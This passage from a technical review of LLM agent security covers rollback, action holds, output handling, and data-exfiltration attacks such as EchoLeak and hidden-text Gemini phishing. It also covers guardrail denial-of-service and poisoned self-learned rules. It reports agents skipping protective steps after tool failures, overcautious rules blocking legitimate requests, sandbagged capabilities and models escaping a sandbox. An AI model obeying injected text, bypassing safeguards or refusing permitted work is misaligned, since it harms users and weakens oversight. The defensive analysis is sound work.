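The test had only 13 problems, but the gap between the last two rows is large. Retrying hardly helped when each attempt started from the damaged state the previous one had left. On a second benchmark, the system solved nine of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, it relied on restarting the failed components. This worked because the artificial faults did not survive a restart, but Chen and colleagues warn that real faults may. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in this area, notes that the evidence for such practices, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

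This kind of undo is also limited against an attacker because the severity score responds to crashes and alerts. A hijacked agent that copied the customer database to a stranger's server would probably leave the service running normally, so the severity would stay the same and the system would keep the change.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies rollback to long engineering tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the model's context and the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write a short note about what went wrong, and restart from there with the note in its context. In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote six test files it was supposed to leave alone. Rewinding to just before that step restored the files and kept the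 repairs.

On 82 tasks with GPT-5.4, the ability to rewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also started agents from 50 runs that had already failed. Agents that could rewind recovered 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that a partial rewind can be worse than none. When the system rewound the context but not the files, the agent remembered an earlier state of the workspace that no longer matched the files, and the success rate fell to 43.9%.

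AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service. In the benchmark, the agent also received feedback after each submission on which requirement it had failed, and a hijacked agent would not have that help. The agent decides when to rewind, and an attacker controlling it would have no reason to do so. Even if someone else started the rewind, the note from the abandoned attempt could carry the attacker's text into the restored context, so a system that uses rewinding against attacks should omit that note or restrict its contents.

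### When a restored agent acts twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint also erases its memory of what it has since done to external systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob, who also runs a service that confirms receipts. Bob makes the service return a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again.

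Banks normally prevent duplicate transfers by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. But the restored model makes up a new number, so the bank treats the two requests as separate, legitimate transfers. In a test with simulated services, all ten restored agents paid twice and none of the ten agents that weren't restored did, so the attacker's gain comes entirely from the recovery feature.

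Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. They found reports of repeated calls or similar side effects for all 12, and none guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token, a single-use code that proves the approval. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

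As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions, stored outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the old result instead of repeating the action. They have not yet tested this, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool the second model as well.

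Ordinary code that compares requests can miss harmful changes and flag required ones. Trofimov and Novikov worked out that treating calls with the same content as duplicates would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 runs, it would also have flagged changes that the task required, such as putting the same product in the cart again for a second order. For a task with a fixed plan, such as the trip, the harness can number the steps before the model starts. A second attempt at step 2 then carries the same reference as the first, whatever the model writes.

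### What a delay buys

An action that has not happened yet needs neither a backup nor a compensation, so a delay can protect even against R4 actions. How much it protects depends on how fast someone notices the problem. Suppose that the time until somebody notices a bad action is exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* hours, which means that the chance of noticing it in the next minute is the same however long it has already been waiting. A hold of *t* hours then catches this share of bad actions:

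P = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With a mean detection time of 6 hours, a 10-minute hold catches 1 − e^(−1/36), or about 3%, and a 24-hour hold catches 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%. The table includes two other detection speeds.

| Hold | Mean detection time 1 hour | Mean 6 hours | Mean 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% | 63% | 3.5% |
| 24 hours | over 99.9% | 98% | 13% |

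An attacker might request the shop's whole daily allowance of $2,000 in refunds at once, and a member of staff who notices during the hold would cancel them all. With a hold of *t* hours and a mean detection time of 6 hours, the expected loss is $2,000 × e^(−*t*/6), or about $1,945 with a 10-minute hold and $37 with a 24-hour one. Most customers can wait a day for a refund, so the longer hold causes the shop little trouble. But an assistant that delayed every email by a day would be useless for arranging dinner tonight.

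The calculation overstates how much a hold helps, for two reasons. It assumes that people are equally likely to notice a problem at any hour, but a 10-minute hold at three in the morning probably catches nothing. More seriously, people often discover a bad action through its effects, as when a customer complains about a cancelled order or a recipient asks about a strange email. A hold delays those effects, so it also delays the complaint or question. The calculation should therefore use the time someone takes to notice a bad action that is still in the queue, which could be far longer than 6 hours if nobody looks at the queue.

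Some bad actions are never noticed. If people eventually notice a share *q* of all bad actions, the hold catches a fraction *q* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)) of them. With *q* = 0.31, the 24-hour hold catches about 30%, and making it longer adds almost nothing.

### Undo without detection

That value of *q* comes from Wang and colleagues, who had a language model annotate the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 29 of them (31%), an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong. The system responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing its plan, but no response fully removed the error. These were ordinary mistakes, mostly in answering questions, and no person checked a sample of the annotations, so the 31% is only a rough guide to how often attacks would be flagged. A competent attacker would presumably be harder to notice.

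In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake again. Similarly, a hijacked agent may obey a malicious email again if it is still in the inbox after the restore, so in both cases somebody has to find the cause as well as the damage.

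Undo is therefore of little use without detection. A shop that still believes a false note in a customer's file won't restore the file from a backup. Detection is also less useful when the damage can't be undone, as is often the case with disclosed secrets. The shop can replace a stolen password to prevent further use, but that doesn't reverse what the thief has already done with it, and a customer's disclosed medical history can't be replaced.

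Research on agents' memory has paid little attention to undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on the memory and other lasting state of agents, and found 269 that deal with retrieving stored information but only 27 that offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only revert a stored fact, and Ding and colleagues expect that fewer still can reverse an effect outside the agent. Reverting the false note would be easy, but the shop would also have to find every refund and summary that relied on it. It could do that only if the agent had recorded, for each action, which notes it used.

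## Handling what the agent outputs

A false note in a customer's file does harm only when a person or program reads it. An employee may open the file in a browser, a reporting program may copy the note into a database, and another agent may load it with the customer's next complaint. If an attacker controlled the note's content, each of them receives the attacker's text from an apparently trusted part of the shop's system.

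*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends treating the model like any other user. This means any system that receives the model's output should check it as carefully as text typed by a stranger. SC Media reports that improper output handling is still on the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten main risks for language model applications.

### Browsers, databases and shells

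Many programs that receive text treat some characters in it as commands. In HTML, which web pages use, the character `<` opens a tag, and a tag can contain a script for the browser to run. Suppose a hijacked agent writes a script into the customer's file. When a member of staff opens the file, the script runs in their browser and can use their login, perhaps to approve a refund far above the agent's own limit. This attack, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker get around tight limits on the agent by reaching someone with wider permissions.

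The usual defense is escaping, in which ordinary code replaces each `<` in the note with `&lt;` before the page displays it. The browser shows `&lt;` as `<` without opening a tag. The script then appears on the screen as text instead of running, which also makes the attack visible.

The treatment has to match the receiver, because text that is harmless in a web page may still contain commands for a database. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection. The shop's programmer writes the query once and leaves a gap for the value:

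`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

If the model fills the gap with a command to delete the orders, the database just finds no order with that number.

This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a database chatbot to delete every table, and the chatbot produces a valid query that does so. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest predefined queries in which the model only fills in the blanks. If users' questions vary too much for that, the shop can at least give the agent a read-only database account.

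A coding agent's output often goes to a shell, which runs whatever commands it receives. Escaping the output would stop those commands from running, so the designer runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and limits on what the code can reach. Without network access, hostile code can still read every file in the sandbox but has no direct way to send them out. OpenAI uses a looser sandbox for the small applications that ChatGPT builds and runs, which detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Any permitted connection is a possible way out, and the models that escaped in July 2026 did so through a package proxy.

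The sandbox protects only the computer that runs the code, and only while the code stays inside. OWASP notes that models sometimes invent the names of software packages, which can lead developers to download malware. Code in a sandbox without network access can't download such a package, but a developer who copies the code to an ordinary computer could install it there.

Output sent to another agent can't be made safe by escaping, because any sentence might work as an instruction. OWASP describes a chatbot that passes its reply unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. Typed handoffs reduce this risk by keeping sentences out of what one agent passes to another.

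### Images that carry data out

A chat assistant could show all its output as plain text, but users want headings, links and pictures. Pictures are the most dangerous because a browser loads them without a click. To load a picture, the browser sends its address to a server, and a hijacked model can put private data in that address. Whoever runs the server can then read the data in its logs, even if no picture appears.

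Microsoft (2025) describes blocking this kind of leak deterministically, meaning the block works whatever the model writes. A classifier that looks for injections can only make an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft compares its approach to the protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors in ordinary software.

The simplest deterministic rule is never to load images from outside servers. Google applies this rule to Gemini, according to a statement quoted by Checkmarx, a software security company. But programs other than the assistant's own window may also fetch addresses. Willison (2024) points out that Slack and Discord fetch links posted in a chat to show a preview, so a hijacked chatbot can leak data just by posting a link. A program that posts to Slack can switch these previews off.

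### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee an email. The vulnerability is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot from public accounts. When an employee asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

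Microsoft had defences at several points along this path. Its injection classifier missed the email, which read like a request to a person. A filter that removed outside links and images from answers didn't recognise every way of writing them. The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but the policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser sent the data to that service, which passed it to the attacker.

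Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, according to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the leak. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would at most have seen what looked like a broken image.

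Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Descriptions of the change are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began stripping embedded images from incoming outside content, along with the style of link the filter had missed. They also mention reports of new options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Even with incoming images stripped, a hijacked model can still write an address itself, so its output needs a check as well.

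Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft's blocks failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big. That may explain why the classifier missed the email. The other two failures, an incomplete filter and a list that allowed too much, were in ordinary code and would have been mistakes with text from any untrusted author.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a similar flaw that researchers at Varonis found a year later in Copilot's enterprise search. This time the victim had to click a link once. Copilot neutralised the formatting in its answers only after it had finished writing them. The browser displayed each answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the protection ran. The request went to an approved Bing service, which then fetched the attacker's address.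 Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too and knows of no malicious use.

### How Safe Url decides

Both Copilot attacks got past a list of trusted domains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on such lists. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's server. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people may learn to click through them without reading. OpenAI had already run into the first problem when researchers at Tenable bypassed an earlier version of its link check through a domain that the check always trusted.

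Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, the current check, Safe Url, tests whether that exact address was already public. It looks for the address in an index built by an OpenAI crawler, which records addresses on the open web much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads the page or image. If a hijacked model makes up an address containing a user's phone number, that address will almost certainly not be in the index.

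If the address is missing, ChatGPT either blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way, or shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation. When it asks, it warns that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user has to confirm every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

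That help page also gives an example of a harmless link that carries personal data. A user in London asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT offers a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. Opening it reveals to the car site that the user lives in London. Such an address may well be in the index, because anyone can search for cars in London. Safe Url would then let ChatGPT fetch it automatically, and fetching the London page rather than the Leeds one would still reveal something about the user.

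An attacker can exploit this with a large set of public pages, because the agent's choice of which page to open can reveal a piece of private data. With 1,000 pages, two choices in a row can distinguish a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit security code in full. A long document would take thousands of choices, so Safe Url protects documents much better than it protects short secrets.

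Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the image leak to OpenAI in 2023, says OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. The post suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would hinder an attacker with a few dozen pages more than one with thousands. The post also cautions that every OpenAI product has to use the check. The Mac and iPhone apps lacked an earlier version.

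OpenAI's posts on Safe Url give no test results. The closest published evidence is in *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tests whether outside content can make an agent disclose a secret it was told to protect. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when accessed through OpenAI's API. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT and don't attribute the difference to any particular defence. Safe Url may have had nothing to do with it, since OpenAI writes that most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

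*The Framing Gap* also tested a list of permitted destinations, which stopped every attack. Unlike a scanner that searches outgoing text for passwords, such a list works no matter how the model encodes the secret. But it blocks legitimate requests to other sites, and it fails if a permitted destination passes data on, as the Teams and Bing services did.

### What a schema check covers

Much of an agent's output goes to a program that expects particular fields. Reddy and Gujral recommend checking such output against a schema and dropping anything that doesn't fit. At the shop, a refund request could have four fields. The schema can check the form of each, and the harness can compare some of them with the shop's records:

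| Field | Schema check | Check against records | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Five digits | The order belongs to the logged-in customer | The complaint may concern another order |
| Amount | Between $0 and $100 | No more than the order's price | The damage may justify less |
| Photo attached | True or false | The customer uploaded an image | The photo may show another vase |
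| Reason | One of four phrases | None | The vase may have arrived intact |

A schema would accept a request for $100 on a $20 order. Checking the request against the order's price catches the error, but only because the shop already knows that price. The shop has no record of the vase's condition on arrival, so the claim "arrived broken" passes every check whether it is true or false.

A schema can cause wrong answers. If the "photo attached" field must be true or false, and the model can't open the attachment, it has to guess. Adding "unclear" to the permitted values lets the harness send the case to a staff member.

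Free-text fields need separate treatment, because a schema that accepts any text also accepts a script or an image address. In a theoretical comparison of defences, Reddy and Gujral expect rules about output format to fail against images that load automatically. The program that displays the text still has to escape it and block remote images.

### The reader as a receiver

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described an attack that needed no image, link or tool, which a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The attacker sends an email containing text that the recipient can't see, such as white text on a white background. When the recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini follows the hidden text and ends the summary with a phone number to call and a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised. According to Startup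 Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, Google had seen no active use of the method and planned further defences.

An assistant that only summarises email satisfies the Rule of Two because it can't send data out or change anything. It still has a sink, because a false warning in the summary can persuade a person to do something the assistant can't. Refusing to load outside images, as Google does, and escaping the output don't prevent this, since the warning contains only ordinary words. A schema that allowed a summary of up to 100 words would also accept it.

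The warning is convincing because it appears in Google's own interface, where a reader may expect a real security alert. The same words in the body of the email would look like any other scam. Figueroa's recommendations therefore include separating AI-generated text from quoted source material on the screen and teaching users that a summary is never an official security alert. How much such advice helps depends on how closely people examine AI answers that look normal.

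Figueroa also suggests removing invisible text before the model reads the email, and scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Removing invisible text would stop this version of the attack, but an attacker could put the instruction in visible text near the end of a long email that the recipient is unlikely to finish. The scan would catch the phone number, but it would also flag a plumber's number in a summary of the plumber's email. A narrower check could flag only numbers that don't appear in the visible part of the message.

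Confirmation requests have a related weakness. In Outlook, the user must approve and send an email that Copilot drafts, and ChatGPT asks the user before it opens some unverified links. If the model writes the explanation in such a request, an attacker who controls the model can make a harmful action sound routine. The harness should therefore write the request itself and show the actual recipient, amount or address.

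## What the system does once a check fires or fails

When a check flags something, a system can ask the user to confirm the action, stop, continue by another route, or deliberately give a worse answer. It has the same options when the check itself fails, as when the shop's fraud check times out.

| Response | At the shop | Who sees the failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The harness refuses the refund and ends the conversation | The customer, and staff if the harness tells them | Honest customers wait, and attackers can cause the stop on purpose |
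| Ask a person | The refund waits for a member of staff | Staff, while the customer sees a delay | Staff time and attention |
| Continue by another route | The agent finds a different way to pay | Often nobody | The new route may lack the old one's protection |
| Degraded answer | The customer gets a weaker or false reply | Only the shop, unless it tells the customer | Honest customers act on a bad answer |

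### Most flagged requests are innocent

Hostile requests are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile requests and 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags are innocent.

| Hostile requests | False-alarm rate | Hostile requests flagged per million | Innocent requests flagged per million | Innocent share of flagged requests |
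|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms changes these shares a great deal, while catching the one attack in 100 that the detector misses would hardly change them. One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second check. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags as a cybersecurity risk to a second check. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, independently of the other, the two together would wrongly flag only 0.01%, as in the second row. Two checks of the same text probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

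False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For comparison, at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure doesn't show what share of flagged users were innocent.

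### Stopping, and attackers who want a stop

If the system stops, an attacker gains nothing from the blocked action, but some attackers only want the system to stop working. A rival of the shop, for example, might be satisfied if the shop's customers got no answers.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, measured how easily an attacker can delay a check that is itself a language model. Such a guardrail reads the agent's working material and proposed action, then reasons about whether to allow the action. The researchers planted text that prolonged this reasoning, and guardrails built on models from several companies generated 13 to 63 times as much text as normal. In a system where several agents shared one guardrail, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and agents queuing behind it waited about two minutes.

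A time limit is the obvious remedy, but then the designer has to decide what happens when the time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tried both defaults on a mock online shop, with hidden text in the pages and a limit of 30 seconds per check:

| Condition | Shopping tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, timeout allows the action | 6 of 10 | 17 |
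| Attack, timeout blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in tasks completed could be due to chance. The timeouts are better evidence. When the system blocked any action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. When it allowed those actions instead, the agent entered payment details and completed a purchase even though 10 checks timed out in 11 steps.

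Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the designer picks. This is true if the same default applies to every action, but a harness could set the default for each action according to how reversible it is. After a timeout, the agent could go on searching for products while a purchase waited for review. The attacker could then delay purchases but could no longer get one through unreviewed. Fixed limits such as the refund cap avoid the problem altogether, because comparing two numbers takes the same time whatever the attacker writes.

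An attacker can also make a check fire when it shouldn't. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, block over 97% of safe requests. The attacker has to know the filter's internal parameters and plant the string in the template that the user's software adds to each request, which is much harder than sending an email. The paper warns that blocking safe requests could cause economic losses or even harm public health, especially in finance and healthcare.

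Stopping is safe only if nothing serious happens while the system is stopped. A refund can usually wait, but if an agent stops sorting a clinic's patient messages by urgency, a message about chest pain may sit unread among requests for repeat prescriptions. The clinic needs a simple backup, like the simple controller in a Simplex system. A short program could forward every message, unsorted, to the nurse on duty. This works only if the nurse has time to read them all, so the clinic has to plan for the extra work before an outage.

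### Safeguards that learn to refuse too much

If a safeguard learns from past attacks, one attack can cause refusals long afterwards. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that reviews what an agent has done and writes a new rule after any episode it judges harmful. In a simulated Slack workspace, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the episode harmful. But SED could then write a rule that treated adding anyone as unsafe, even when the instruction didn't come from untrusted text.

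After this one episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from all 50. It did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and none of 60 injection attempts succeeded. A designer who tracked only the attack success rate would have seen a perfect defence. With further ordinary use, the agent's completion rate on the legitimate requests rose to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

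Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. The first shows the rule-writing model a similar legitimate request alongside the attack. The second automatically generates legitimate requests, tests each new rule on them, and has the model narrow any rule that would block them. In a separate batch of runs, the poisoned agent completed 52% of legitimate requests without either remedy, 82% with the first, and 88% with the second. With another model as the agent, the first remedy worked better, raising the completion rate from 44% to 72%, while the second raised it to 60%. Neither restored full performance, partly because an agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule allowed it.

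The attack works only if the agent obeys the original injection. Three newer models resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. However, Noor and Jiang saw SED write restrictive rules with no attacker present, after it mistook harmless episodes, such as adding a colleague, for harmful ones. They did not measure how often this happens. At the base rate in the example, a defence that learned from every flagged episode would learn almost entirely from harmless ones.

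### Asking a person

For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to fail closed when no reviewer is available. The reviewer can look up facts that the agent can't, or phone the customer, and an honest user usually loses only some time.

At two minutes each, reviewing the 10,098 flagged requests in the example would take about 337 hours and turn up 99 attacks. Someone who approves about 100 harmless requests for every hostile one will probably start approving requests by habit. An attacker can also fill a reviewer's eight-hour day by sending 240 messages written to set off the check.

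These drawbacks are a reason to save human review for actions where a mistake would be expensive or permanent. The shop might send staff only the flagged refunds above $50 and rely on its caps to limit the loss from the rest.

### Continuing by another route

An agent that can't use one tool will often look for another way to finish the task. Designers sometimes want this, as OpenAI does with Safe Url, but the new method may lack a protection that the first one had.

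In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by making tools fail on purpose. Seven models carried out 12 kinds of task, each requiring a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. Nothing stopped the agent from skipping the step. In some runs the researchers made the protective tool fail, in others they introduced faults at random, and in the rest every tool worked.

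The agents dropped the protection after a failure and went ahead in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. The difference is partly due to how often the agents ran into a fault. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so someone who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

The agents received no injected instructions to skip anything, so a filter for malicious instructions would have caught nothing. An attacker may be able to cause such a failure without breaking into the agent's system. If the agent's application shares a scanning service quota with another application, an attacker who controls the other application can use up the quota. The agent's scan then fails while its upload tool still works.

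Even when every tool worked, the agents carried out a sensitive operation without protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had skipped the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Several of the models were small or old, so the average rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

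Better error messages did not solve the problem. In another experiment with four models, agents dropped protections about equally often whether the tool reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown status. In 68 runs, an agent planned to go ahead even after a verification tool confirmed that the protective step had not succeeded.

### Attaching requirements to effects

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to an effect, such as a file leaving the system, rather than to the agent's plan. Whatever route the agent takes, ARGUS checks the same conditions just before the effect happens. An upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorisation, both of which must cover that file's exact contents and that destination. If the scanner fails, the authorisation remains valid, but the upload still needs a successful scan. If the agent edits the file after the scan,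 the file needs a new scan.

The agent can also submit a new plan for ARGUS to try out on copies of the files. A plan that copies a file and then edits the original passes, but the same two operations in reverse order fail because the copy no longer preserves the original contents. ARGUS checks the conditions again when the plan runs on the real files, since an authorisation may have expired in the meantime. In one scripted test, a payment fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval, and ARGUS required a new approval even though 21 was still within the permitted limit.

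Ma and colleagues compared four models with and without this enforcement. They observed 97 violations without it and none in 576 scheduled runs with it. As they point out, a correctly built gate should produce zero, so the result mainly confirms that ARGUS worked as designed on these tasks. ARGUS can't protect against a tool that reaches the outside world without passing through the gate.

The effect on completed tasks was less predictable. When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained what was missing and how the agent could still meet the requirement, it finished 21 of 33. With the same explanation, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35.

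DeepSeek V4 Pro needed little help beyond blocking. Without enforcement, it completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection in only 19, whereas with blocking alone it completed nearly all 36 safely. It could evidently find a safe way to complete the tasks, but often used it only when ARGUS blocked the unsafe one.

The shop would require a completed fraud check before any money leaves, whichever tool sends it. If the fraud check is down, the harness blocks the refund and tells the agent it can pass the case to staff. The agent then can't get around the check by issuing store credit, provided the designer has listed store credit as money leaving.

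### Circuit breakers

A system can also interfere with the answer itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changed models so that they break down when they start to produce something harmful. As a model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called representations. The researchers trained a modified model to change these numbers on examples of harmful text and keep them the same on ordinary text, by minimising:

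loss = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)) + *b* × ‖*h* − *h′*‖

Here *h* is the original model's representation and *h′* the modified model's. The first term uses the harmful examples. Its cosine is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so training pushes the modified model away from the states that lead to a harmful answer. The second term penalises any change on the ordinary examples. The weight *a* falls during training while *b* rises.

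When the modified model starts a harmful answer, its output should turn into nonsense or a refusal, whatever wording the attacker used. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate across the attacks tested fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from about 2% to 3.4% on one of the two models tested and to 6.2% on the other.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later tested the modified Llama model with an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several messages, and 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded. Language models scored these attempts, and their scores did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

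*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found circuit breakers more robust in a different test. The researchers edited models' internal activity to recover an ability they showed only when given a password. The method recovered 99% of the ability from a model with an ordinary lock and none from one with circuit breakers. But the study tested only fixed edits, and it notes that stronger attacks tailored to each input defeat circuit breakers.

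Anyone who reads the resulting nonsense can see that something went wrong, and a broken tool call will usually fail the harness's checks. But circuit breakers depend on harmful text being different from ordinary text. They would probably do little to protect the shop, because a refund call looks much the same whether the customer told the truth or lied.

### Decoy replies

A decoy reply makes the attack look successful. The shop's agent might tell a suspected fraudster that a refund is on its way when the shop has sent nothing. The fraudster may wait several days before trying again and won't know which message set off the detector.

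Security teams use a similar trick called a honeypot, a fake computer set up to attract intruders and watch what they do. Few people have an honest reason to connect to a honeypot, so nearly every visitor is suspicious. But a decoy reply goes to anyone the detector flags in an ordinary service. At the base rate in the example, 99 of every 100 recipients would be honest customers waiting for money that the shop never sent. The reply could also mislead the shop's own staff, unless the harness marks it as a decoy in the customer's file.

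### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Some AI companies send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Innocent users still get an answer, and people seeking dangerous help get a less useful one. In 2026, OpenAI did this with its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, when automated checks detected signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI acknowledged that the checks might affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes a message saying that OpenAI planned to add notifications about the rerouting, so at least some users had no notice in the product at that stage. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that rerouted users saw a notice by the end of April and identifies the weaker model as GPT-5.2.

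Anthropic went further in hiding a restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. Requests about building frontier language models stayed with Fable, which would answer less effectively without telling the user. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card, which lists possible methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated in the card that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

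According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, users could learn of the policy only from a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or refuse openly. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible. The system card's 11 June changelog entry records the switch to a visible fallback. The apps now show users which model answered. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

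Anthropic's later *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users see a notice at every fallback and a label on the answer. They can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead. But even an announced fallback can make a model less useful. Anthropic later wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development because it still passed requests on topics such as virology and molecular design to a weaker model.

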